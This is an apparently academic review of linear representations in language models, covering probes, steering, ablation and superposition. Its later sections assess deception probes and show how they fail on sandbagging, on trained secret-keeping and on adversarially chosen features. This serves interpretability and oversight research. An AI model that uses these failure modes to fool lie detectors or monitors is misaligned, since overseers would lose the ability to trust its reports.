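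A component's length is also an imperfect guide to its effect on behaviour. If a model refuses a request only when a signal is strong, removing 56% of that signal could stop every refusal while leaving the concept easy to read. A short component can also have a large effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) searched steering vectors in three model families for "sharp" directions, along which the model's behavioural loss curves most steeply. Removing the sharp part typically left a vector whose cosine with the original was above 0.974, so by Pythagoras the removed part was less than 23% of the original length. Yet steering along sharp directions pushed behaviour the wrong way in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs.

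### Interference from other features

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a linear reading of a feature into signal, cross-talk and residual. The signal comes from the feature itself, the cross-talk is interference from other active features, and the residual is anything the model of features leaves out.

To estimate the cross-talk, suppose k other features are active at strength 1 and point in independent random directions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to one. Spread over d dimensions, they average 1/d each, so a random direction typically overlaps with a fixed probe by about 1/√d, with either sign. For d = 4096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. Independent overlaps partly cancel, and it is their variances that add, so the total noise is about

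√(k/d) = √(100/4096) = 0.16

for 100 active features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution for random Gaussian directions, which differs from this estimate only by a factor close to one.

For a single probe, noise of 0.16 against a signal of 1 is tolerable. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature would have to be 3.2 standard deviations above zero to register, which happens about once in 1,500 readings. But someone who reads a million features at once would get nearly 700 false positives on every input. By the leading-order formula of Li and colleagues,

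d ≈ k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

getting all m = 1,000,000 readings right on a typical input with k = 100 takes about 6,900 dimensions.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the active features are a random selection. An adversary who knows the directions can choose features that all push the probe the same way, and Li and colleagues show that the interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Suppose the million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The 100 that overlap most with the probe have an average overlap of about 0.062, so together they add 6.2 to the reading, six times what the real feature contributes. Choosing the 100 most negative overlaps would hide the real feature. The adversary would also need a text that activates that combination, and such a text may not exist.

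Other models of superposition also show a gap between typical and worst cases. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask when a simple thresholded readout can identify exactly which on-or-off features are active. The readout works for almost all inputs with up to about d/log m active features, but it works for every input only up to about √d, even with the most favourable arrangement of directions. Ignoring constants, these limits are roughly 300 and 64 features when d = 4096 and m is a million.

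Real features also tend to occur together, unlike randomly selected ones. If 100 active features each overlapped with the probe by a typical 0.016, all with the same sign, their combined error would be 1.6 instead of 0.16. Correlation can also reduce error. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely appear together can point in opposite directions with little interference.

A probe may also pick up interference that the model filters out. A network that computes with overlapping features needs some way to suppress this interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models respond differently to true feature directions than to random ones, in the way such filtering would require. The √(k/d) estimate therefore describes the probe's error and not necessarily the model's.

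### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues turn the worst case into a general limit. Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k of which are active at once. They recall a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover mostly-zero signals from few measurements: about

d = k log(m/k)

dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough to store the features so that some procedure can recover them exactly. The procedure searches for the smallest set of strengths that explains the activation, and it is not linear.

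Reading every feature with a linear probe, to within a fixed error ε, takes more dimensions than storing them. The k² log m dimensions from the background section are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, again up to constants that depend on ε. This lower bound is about k/log k times the storage bound, or roughly 20 times when k = 100. It applies when m is larger than about 5k³/ε², which is 20 million features for k = 100 and ε = 0.5.

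A space of k² log m dimensions is enough because random directions in it overlap by less than ε/k, so k active features cannot disturb any reading by more than k × ε/k = ε. The k² arises because keeping every overlap this small takes a number of dimensions proportional to 1/(ε/k)².

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues record each probe's response to each feature in an m-by-m table. The table's rank is at most d, and a low-rank table with diagonal entries near 1 must have some large entries off the diagonal. This holds for every sufficiently large group of features, so interfering pairs are common, and by a counting argument some probe has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input that activates only those k features moves the reading by more than ε.

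Safety probes usually apply a threshold instead of measuring a feature's strength, and the limit still applies to them. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for classifying on-or-off features. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function to the probe does not avoid the limit either.

These bounds cover every possible combination of k features, so they do not conflict with the √(k/d) estimate for typical inputs. They show that a layer can hold a feature that no linear probe reads reliably on every input, but not that any given probe will fail.

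In a small example from Shi and colleagues, two features that are each either 0 or 1 share a single dimension, with activation h = z₁ − z₂. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, estimating z₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise produces an error only when both are present, and accounts for about 95% of the variance in z₁. The best linear estimate accounts for 50%, however rare the features become. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

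### Straight steps on a curve

Some concepts lie along curves, and steering in a straight line will leave a curve. Take a circle of radius 1 as the simplest case. Starting from the point (1, 0), the circle's own direction is (0, 1), and a step of length t along it leads to (1, t). That point is √(1 + t²) from the centre, so it misses the circle by

√(1 + t²) − 1.

On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.2 along the tangent ends 0.02 away from the circle, and a step of 1 ends 0.41 away. For a small step t on a circle of radius R, this error is about t²/(2R), so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

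Experiments with artificial curved surfaces show the same pattern. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight and curved steering performed about equally well at low curvature. As curvature increased, straight steering did much worse than curved steering, and the gap widened with stronger steering.

When a concept's values lie on a curve, a steering vector computed from two class means cuts across the inside of the curve. If the means are a quarter-turn apart on the unit circle, the halfway point is 0.71 from the centre and misses the circle by 0.29. If they are on opposite sides, the halfway point is the centre, which is equally far from every value of the concept.

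*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a side effect of steering in a straight line when a model's activations follow a bent path. A small Llama model learned to predict numbers from a bell curve after being given lists of numbers drawn from it. As the curve's mean varied, the activations traced a bent path. When the researchers steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the bent path kept the spread closer to its original value.

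Distance from a curve measures error only if the points on the curve represent something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether they do for the days of the week. The fitted circle might only join seven separate states, in which case a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could lie exactly on the circle but represent nothing.

Curvature also turns a concept's direction, so a fixed probe becomes tilted relative to it. On a circle, the direction of increase has turned 90 degrees a quarter of the way round and 180 degrees halfway round. A probe or steering vector from one part of the curve therefore works nearby, stops working further away, and may eventually do the reverse of what its user intended. Sarfati and colleagues found the loss of accuracy in their model, where a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked on neighbouring pairs of means but became less accurate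 on more distant pairs. Steering harder doesn't solve the problem. On a unit circle, a push of length t from (1, 0) along the initial direction reaches (1, t), which is at an angle of arctan t from the start. That angle is always less than 90 degrees, so no such push gets even a quarter of the way round.

### Gradual losses and reversals

A departure weakens a conclusion gradually as long as the quantity behind it keeps its sign. The conclusion reverses when that sign changes.

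| Departure | Small | Larger | What reverses the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted probe, D = 3 | 10°: AUROC 0.98 | 60°: 0.86 | A negative Mahalanobis cosine |
| Direction changes in 5% of inputs, D = 3 | By 60°: average 0.98 | By 120°: average 0.94 | An input from a context turned past 90° |
| Tilted ablation | 10°: 17% remains | 26°: 44% remains | Any remainder, if the claim is that nothing is left |
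| Interference, d = 4096 | 10 features: noise 0.05 | 400 features: 0.31 | Features that all push the same way |
| Straight step on a unit circle | 0.2: misses by 0.02 | 1: misses by 0.41 | Using the same vector on the far side |

If errors in the geometry only weaken a result gradually, the claim that a model represents a concept usually still holds, but with a lower measured value. The claim that the model uses the concept can also hold if the intervention still has a clear effect. But if an ablated direction is off by even a few degrees, the claim that the concept is gone becomes false, although most of the concept has been removed. When a low score on a lie-detection probe is taken as evidence of honesty, reversals are the dangerous errors, because in a context where the direction is inverted, a lie lowers the score and looks like stronger evidence of honesty.

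Checking for a reversal takes far less data than measuring an angle. Suppose an overseer has ten separate pairs from one context, each with a known lie and a known honest statement. A probe with an AUROC of 0.86 in that context will rank at least six of the ten pairs correctly more than 99% of the time, while an inverted probe with an AUROC of 0.14 will almost never rank more than four correctly. The overseer can only run this check on contexts it knows about.

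## How to test the geometry of a real model

The calculations above assumed we knew the tilt of a probe or the bend of a curve. In a real model, an auditor has to measure these using labelled examples and access to the activations. Each of the tests below can give a wrong answer, so most need a control.

### A linear probe against a nonlinear one

To test whether a model represents a concept linearly, an auditor can train a linear probe and a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, on the same activations and score both on new examples. If the flexible classifier does clearly better, that counts against linearity, because the activations seem to carry information about the concept that no single direction captures.

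However, a flexible classifier may compute the concept from other features the model represents. Suppose a model has one direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether the speaker affirms or denies it. The speaker lies by affirming a falsehood or denying a truth. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe for lying has an AUROC of 0.5, while a small network can combine the two directions and detect every lie. The network's success supports a presence claim, and an overseer who only needs to detect lies can use the network. But its success doesn't show that the model has a concept of lying, let alone that the model uses one.

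Control labels help show how much a classifier can learn by memorising. The auditor gives every city in a set of statements a random label, trains both the linear probe and the flexible classifier to predict it, and tests them on new statements about the same cities. Suppose the linear probe scores 90% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones, while the flexible classifier scores 96% and 88%. The flexible classifier's six extra points on the real labels are then poor evidence against linearity, because it can memorise so much more. There is no agreed rule for how large the gap between real-label and random-label scores should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers argued for years, without agreement, over how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

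A poor linear score may also mean that the auditor chose the wrong concept, as in the Othello experiment. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They made little progress with probes at first. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

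### Curves that a linear probe reads well

Even if the two classifiers perform equally well, the concept may not lie along one line. For example, Haiku has to track the number of characters since the last line break to determine whether the next word fits. A linear probe on an early layer explains 98.5% of the variance in this count. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance.

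A linear readout can fit well even when the representation is curved. For example, if values are spread evenly along a half circle, the best linear readout explains 98.6% of their variance.

Interventions suggest that Haiku uses the curve. Deleting the subspace that contains it did much more harm than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. Replacing just the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would work badly because, with 150 counts on it, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest activations would be enormous. A curve can also be rotated, and some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, which lets them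 detect that the end of the line is near.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

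as latitude and longitude might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line through the data. A high separability index and a low mixture index are evidence against a one-dimensional account. For the days of the week in GPT-2, an older language model, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.48.

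The search that found this feature grouped similar entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, and all three formed circles. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also had circles for days and months and could do calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama solved 29 and 143.

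To test whether the models used the circles, Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a problem about the other day. GPT-2 also had circles, but it solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. The GPT-2 results therefore support the claim that the circles are present, but not that the model uses them for calendar arithmetic.

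Others have found similar shapes. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows curves for colours, dates and years, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the seam of a baseball. Sarfati and colleagues found a bent path for the mean of a bell curve.

These results weaken the assumption that a concept has one direction, but all of them concern ordered quantities that researchers could label in advance. The researchers found no curve for deception or refusal, and their method is much harder to apply to concepts without an obvious scale. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why their search found so few interpretable features of this kind. The circles lie in flat two-dimensional subspaces, so ordinary linear methods can find them if the auditor allows more than one direction.

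### Where linear readings hold up

A curved representation can still be easy to read linearly. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with one linear direction for each of nine means, from 300 to 700, along their bent path. It picked the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer of the small Llama model and 99% at the last. A more complex classifier could barely improve on the last-layer result.

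Models may also straighten a representation before they use it. Near the end of Haiku's computation, the representations of the space left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

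Other research also favours linear readings. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) list studies that found linearly encoded variables in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and truthfulness. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model demonstrably used a variable that it stored nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information nonlinearly, using a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position.

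This record is weaker than it looks, because the studies on the list searched only with linear tools and would have missed any nonlinear structure. Better evidence comes from predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a study in which variables found with linear methods helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

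### Removing a direction and training again

A linear probe can predict a concept well even if its direction captures only part of that concept. To check, an auditor can project the direction out of every activation, train a new linear probe on what is left, and score it on fresh examples. If the new probe still predicts the concept, the first direction missed part of it. Repeating this until new probes do no better than guessing gives a rough count of the directions involved. Researchers have done this for the concept of truth.

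On a circle of weekdays with radius 1, for example, removing the direction that points at Monday leaves the seven days at 0, ±0.43, ±0.78 and ±0.97 along the other axis. All seven are still distinct, so removing the weekday information takes a second round.

The count depends on which direction the auditor removes. In the background section's example of two clouds, the means, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), differ along a single line. If the auditor projects out the logistic regression direction, (9, 1), the only axis left is (−1, 9). Along it the means are still 1.77 apart, with noise of 2.98, so a new probe has an AUROC of

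Φ(1.77 / (2.98 × √2)) = 0.66.

This is the part of the difference that (9, 1) does not capture, though it looks like a second direction for the concept. A new linear probe scores 0.50 after one round of projecting out the difference of means, (1, 1).

A score of 0.50 after a concept is removed shows only that no *linear* probe can still find it. A new probe can also appear to find a concept that is gone. This is common when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the probe can then separate its training data by chance. The probe therefore has to be scored on examples it was not trained on, and a run with shuffled labels gives the score to expect from guessing.

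### Directions fitted in different contexts

An auditor can test constancy by fitting the direction separately in each context, such as plain statements and role-play. A low or negative cosine similarity between the fitted directions counts against constancy.

Noise alone can produce a low cosine. Suppose two classes are D = 3 standard deviations apart in a space of d = 4,096 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction, and the auditor has n = 500 examples of each. The squared length of the true difference of means is D² = 9, and estimation error adds about 2d/n = 16.4 to it. Two independent fits *in the same context* then have a cosine of only about

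9 / (9 + 16.4) = 0.35.

With 5,000 examples of each class, the cosine rises to 0.85. An auditor should therefore split the data from one context in half, fit each half separately, and use the cosine between the two fits as the baseline for comparisons between contexts.

A more direct test is to train a probe in one context and score it in the other. The AUROC shows whether the probe still ranks examples correctly, and the error rates at the original threshold show whether the zero point has moved. A good score can still mislead if both contexts share a confounding feature, such as longer answers when the model lies.

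Poor transfer can also result from a poor fit. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to weekday activations at layer 8 and used it to intervene at layer 6, where it had almost no effect. When they instead fitted the circle within the plane from the sparse autoencoder, also at layer 8, intervening at layer 6 worked well. The geometry had carried over between layers, but the first fit had not captured it.

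Angles can also change with context. Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean of the bell curve with its spread fixed, then the spread with the mean fixed, and found two roughly perpendicular curves. But they could not predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding the two movements. Two concepts that look independent around one starting point may therefore interact elsewhere.

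### Adding a direction and taking it away

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses a direction. Many researchers test this by steering, but steering along a direction that is only related to the one the model uses can also change its behaviour.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's first coordinate exceeds 1, and an auditor's probe uses the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 0) leads to a refusal. Subtracting 2r moves it to (0.8, −1.6), and the refusal stops. Subtracting a larger multiple of r lowers the first coordinate further, so the auditor also sees a convincing dose response. But ablating r from the original activation gives (1.28, −0.96), and the model still refuses. Steering worked because r overlaps with the direction that controls refusal, but the overlap is only partial, so ablating r left the first coordinate above 1.

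An independent researcher turned this contrast into a "necessity check" for safety probes in a 2026 forum post. The small experiment covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a handful of models, and compared difference-of-means directions with logistic regression directions. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the post's table lists one at 0.49. Stronger steering along each direction also changed behaviour more.

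Ablation gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced it |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed in three of four saved versions |

The proposed explanation is that activations also vary within each class, for example with formality or length, and that a difference of means picks up some of this variation when it correlates with the label. The remedy is to project out the direction of greatest within-class variation and recompute the difference of means. In Gemma 2, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the old one, and ablating it cut refusals by 17 points.

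The check keeps the original direction if its cosine with the refitted direction is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the refitted one. It then ablates the chosen direction at every token and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. Across 22 cases, the check accepted 17 directions and raised an alarm in the other five, and all 22 results were correct according to the post. But the researcher chose the 0.80 cut-off using the same cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them identically. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how the check would perform on other models or behaviours.

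Measuring small effects also requires large samples. To detect a rise in refusals from 90% to 93%, you need about 660 prompts with the ablation and 660 without it.

If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may still use it, because later layers can rebuild the signal or a backup pathway can take over. If ablation has an effect, the cause may be general damage, which is why Gurnee and colleagues compared their ablation with a random one. Ablating one direction can also affect another at right angles to it, because later layers mix them. Still, passing both the steering and ablation tests is much stronger evidence that the model uses a direction than passing the steering test alone.

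### Why linearity cannot simply be dropped

A test can allow for curved concepts by using any nonlinear map. With good controls, this can work for testing whether a concept is present in a model, but it can make a test of *how* the model computes something worthless.

To test a claim that a model carries out a particular algorithm, an auditor picks one of the algorithm's internal variables, such as "are the first two objects the same?", and an invertible map φ that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The auditor runs the model on two inputs, copies those coordinates from the second run into the first, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the model finish the first run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Researchers usually restrict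 φ to rotations and other linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, which amounts to assuming that the layer encodes the variable linearly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on φ, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
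- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, each coordinate of φ's output can encode the *entire* input. Suppose the auditor swaps a coordinate between the runs on inputs 3 and 8. The result combines the code for 8 with the code for 3, which no single input would produce. These codes determine the algorithm's answer, so φ⁻¹ can map the combination to an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough unused activations because the inputs and their combinations are countable and a continuous space has uncountably many points. The swap therefore always succeeds, whatever the network was computing.

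This proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from data, using reversible neural networks as φ. In one task, a small network had to decide whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or differed in both. With linear maps, the accuracy for two candidate algorithms dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were hard to find there. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, which reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

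The result was starker for language models, where the task was to name the recipient in sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these cases, because a random network doesn't solve the task.

In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own skill, which began to appear around training step 3,000. By the end of training, the maps' accuracy was close to perfect. A sufficiently complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, so its accuracy was not evidence of what the model had learned. Linear maps are not fully reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

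The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss a variable the model stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map will find any variable the auditor looks for. Linearity is therefore both a hypothesis about models and a limit on how much the auditor's map can compute by itself. An auditor who drops it needs another limit on the map.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and propose that a good explanation must also generalise, meaning that it should predict what the model does on inputs that weren't used to find it. They also describe the arbitrary maps as strikingly hard to learn, but that fits only one of the algorithms in the equality task, for which every kind of map stayed near 50%. The generalisation requirement has better support, because Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

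An auditor can fix the form of φ in advance, repeat the search on a randomly initialised copy of the model, and hold some names or topics out of the search to use in a final test. If the search succeeds equally well on the random copy, its success provides no evidence about the trained model.

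## Lie detectors across different kinds of lie

The best-known claim these tests apply to is that a language model has one direction for truth or deception, and that a linear probe along it detects lies in general. Lies differ in their subject, their motive and how the model came to tell them. One probe can catch them all only if the direction stays constant across these differences.

### From true statements to intended lies

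In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labelled examples. Their method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and looks for a direction along which the two get opposite scores. But the search may find a direction that tracks what most people believe instead of what is true, because a statement and its negation are rarely both popular.

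A year later, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements and found that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual claims linearly. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, their probes transferred between datasets, and editing the activations made a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. For plain statements of fact, this supports the claim that models both contain and use a representation of truth.

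Some early probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann tested Burns's method and another by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and found that neither generalised even in very basic ways. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that models represent truth along two dimensions, one for truth in general and one whose sign flips when a statement contains a negation.

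Suppose true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while true negated statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative statements points along (1, 1) and gives every negated statement a score of 0. If the second coordinate is twice as large, the probe points along (1, 2) and misclassifies negated statements, scoring true ones −3 and false ones 3. Training on both kinds of statement gives the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four groups correctly.

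*Truth is Universal* reports that, with this repair, a detector trained on simple statements reached 95% accuracy on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for Burns's method. A reader asked whether the general direction might itself be a mixture of other features, and the reply was that nobody could rule this out without testing more kinds of text.

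Probes can confuse truth with other things besides negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes that confuse it with the answer the instructions call for. When a model follows honest instructions, that answer is also the true one, so a probe trained only on such cases can't distinguish the two. If the instructions then call for a lie, the probe can rank false answers above true ones, even though the activations still contain information about which answer is true.

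Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) designed a probe for the intention to deceive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a logistic regression on the model's activations to distinguish the two instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the statement true or false.

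The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. Correcting the threshold lowered the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC.

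### Directions that differ between tasks

Each task may have its own truth direction, which is a more serious problem for a general detector. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets, but mostly failed between subjects as different as biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the other six directions.

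"Orthogonal" overstates this result. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. Also, the study concerns wrong answers, most of which are mistakes rather than lies. A probe for correctness may measure the model's confidence, which could easily look different in arithmetic and in trivia.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B using Goldowsky-Dill's design, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

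Probes using the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the mean to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper bound because the researchers chose each winning probe on the same data they used to score it. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, picking the one that scored highest by luck would look like an improvement. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain. When they picked a winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases.

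The largest single gain was on a set of lies told under pressure about known facts, where the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best targeted probe had 0.697. Much of this gain came from undoing an inversion, since reversing the original probe's scores would have given 0.626.

These tests supported linearity more than constancy. For nine of the ten datasets, a linear probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore represented the distinction linearly in nearly every dataset, but a direction learned from other data often failed to detect it.

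### Whether nonlinear probes help

If one straight direction cannot cover every kind of lie, a more flexible probe might. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies that openly available models told in their own words. They trained a linear probe and a quadratic one, which can also use products of coordinates, mostly on other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained linear probes on examples from each test set, reading the activations after a follow-up question. The AUROCs for Mistral Small 24B, about two-thirds of the way through the network, were:

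| Kind of lie | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Linear probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a persuasion game | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe did no better overall, and both probes were almost completely inverted on denials of hazardous knowledge. A more flexible probe can fit its training lies more closely, but that doesn't help if the new lies look different. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe raised the score on these denials from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still only about chance. Sparse features did no better than raw activations, and training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best choice for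 any test set.

Some of the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had an automated reviewer check the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and the reviewer disagreed with the marked correct answer in 34% of Llama 3.3 70B's supposed lies. A poor score on that set may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the probe.

Training probes on much larger and more varied data seems to help more than only making them more flexible. *Telling FIBS* used 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, half honest and half containing a falsehood that contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The researchers tested four kinds of probe, from averaged linear probes to a small transformer, on politically sensitive falsehoods from models developed in China. These lies contradict nothing in the conversation, yet all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on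 every model except the smallest. The flexible probes did better when a hint had led a model to change its answer to an exam question.

These results do not establish a single lie direction, because even the linear detector averages separate probes from several layers. The method also relies on a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and subtracts the score for one prepared answer from the score for the opposite answer. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, which corrects for one of the ways constancy can fail.

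*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes, which likewise differ mainly in their training data. Researchers who want a broader detector should therefore start by collecting more kinds of lie, and try a more flexible detector if a linear probe trained on all of them still falls short.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Most of these detectors were built on lies that researchers had asked for. A model that has learned to keep a secret may be harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny having it. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

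Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. For Goldowsky-Dill's design, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The drop was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.65, for a new probe that reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?"

The threshold was part of the problem, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. Labelled examples from the new setting could correct the threshold, but not the weaker ranking. When the researchers prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret instead of training it to, the follow-up probe scored 0.85 and Goldowsky-Dill's design scored 0.50. Training the model therefore seems to have made the follow-up probe less effective, while Goldowsky-Dill's design could not handle this kind of lie even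 when the model was only prompted.

*Telling FIBS* reports better results on seven of the same kinds of secret-keeping model and one new kind. A small transformer probe, trained separately for each model, had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender secrets, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms at maths. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie, did as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The probe's success is encouraging for lie detection, but it isn't evidence that activations revealed something that questioning could not.

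### General and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. To test this, the researchers wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

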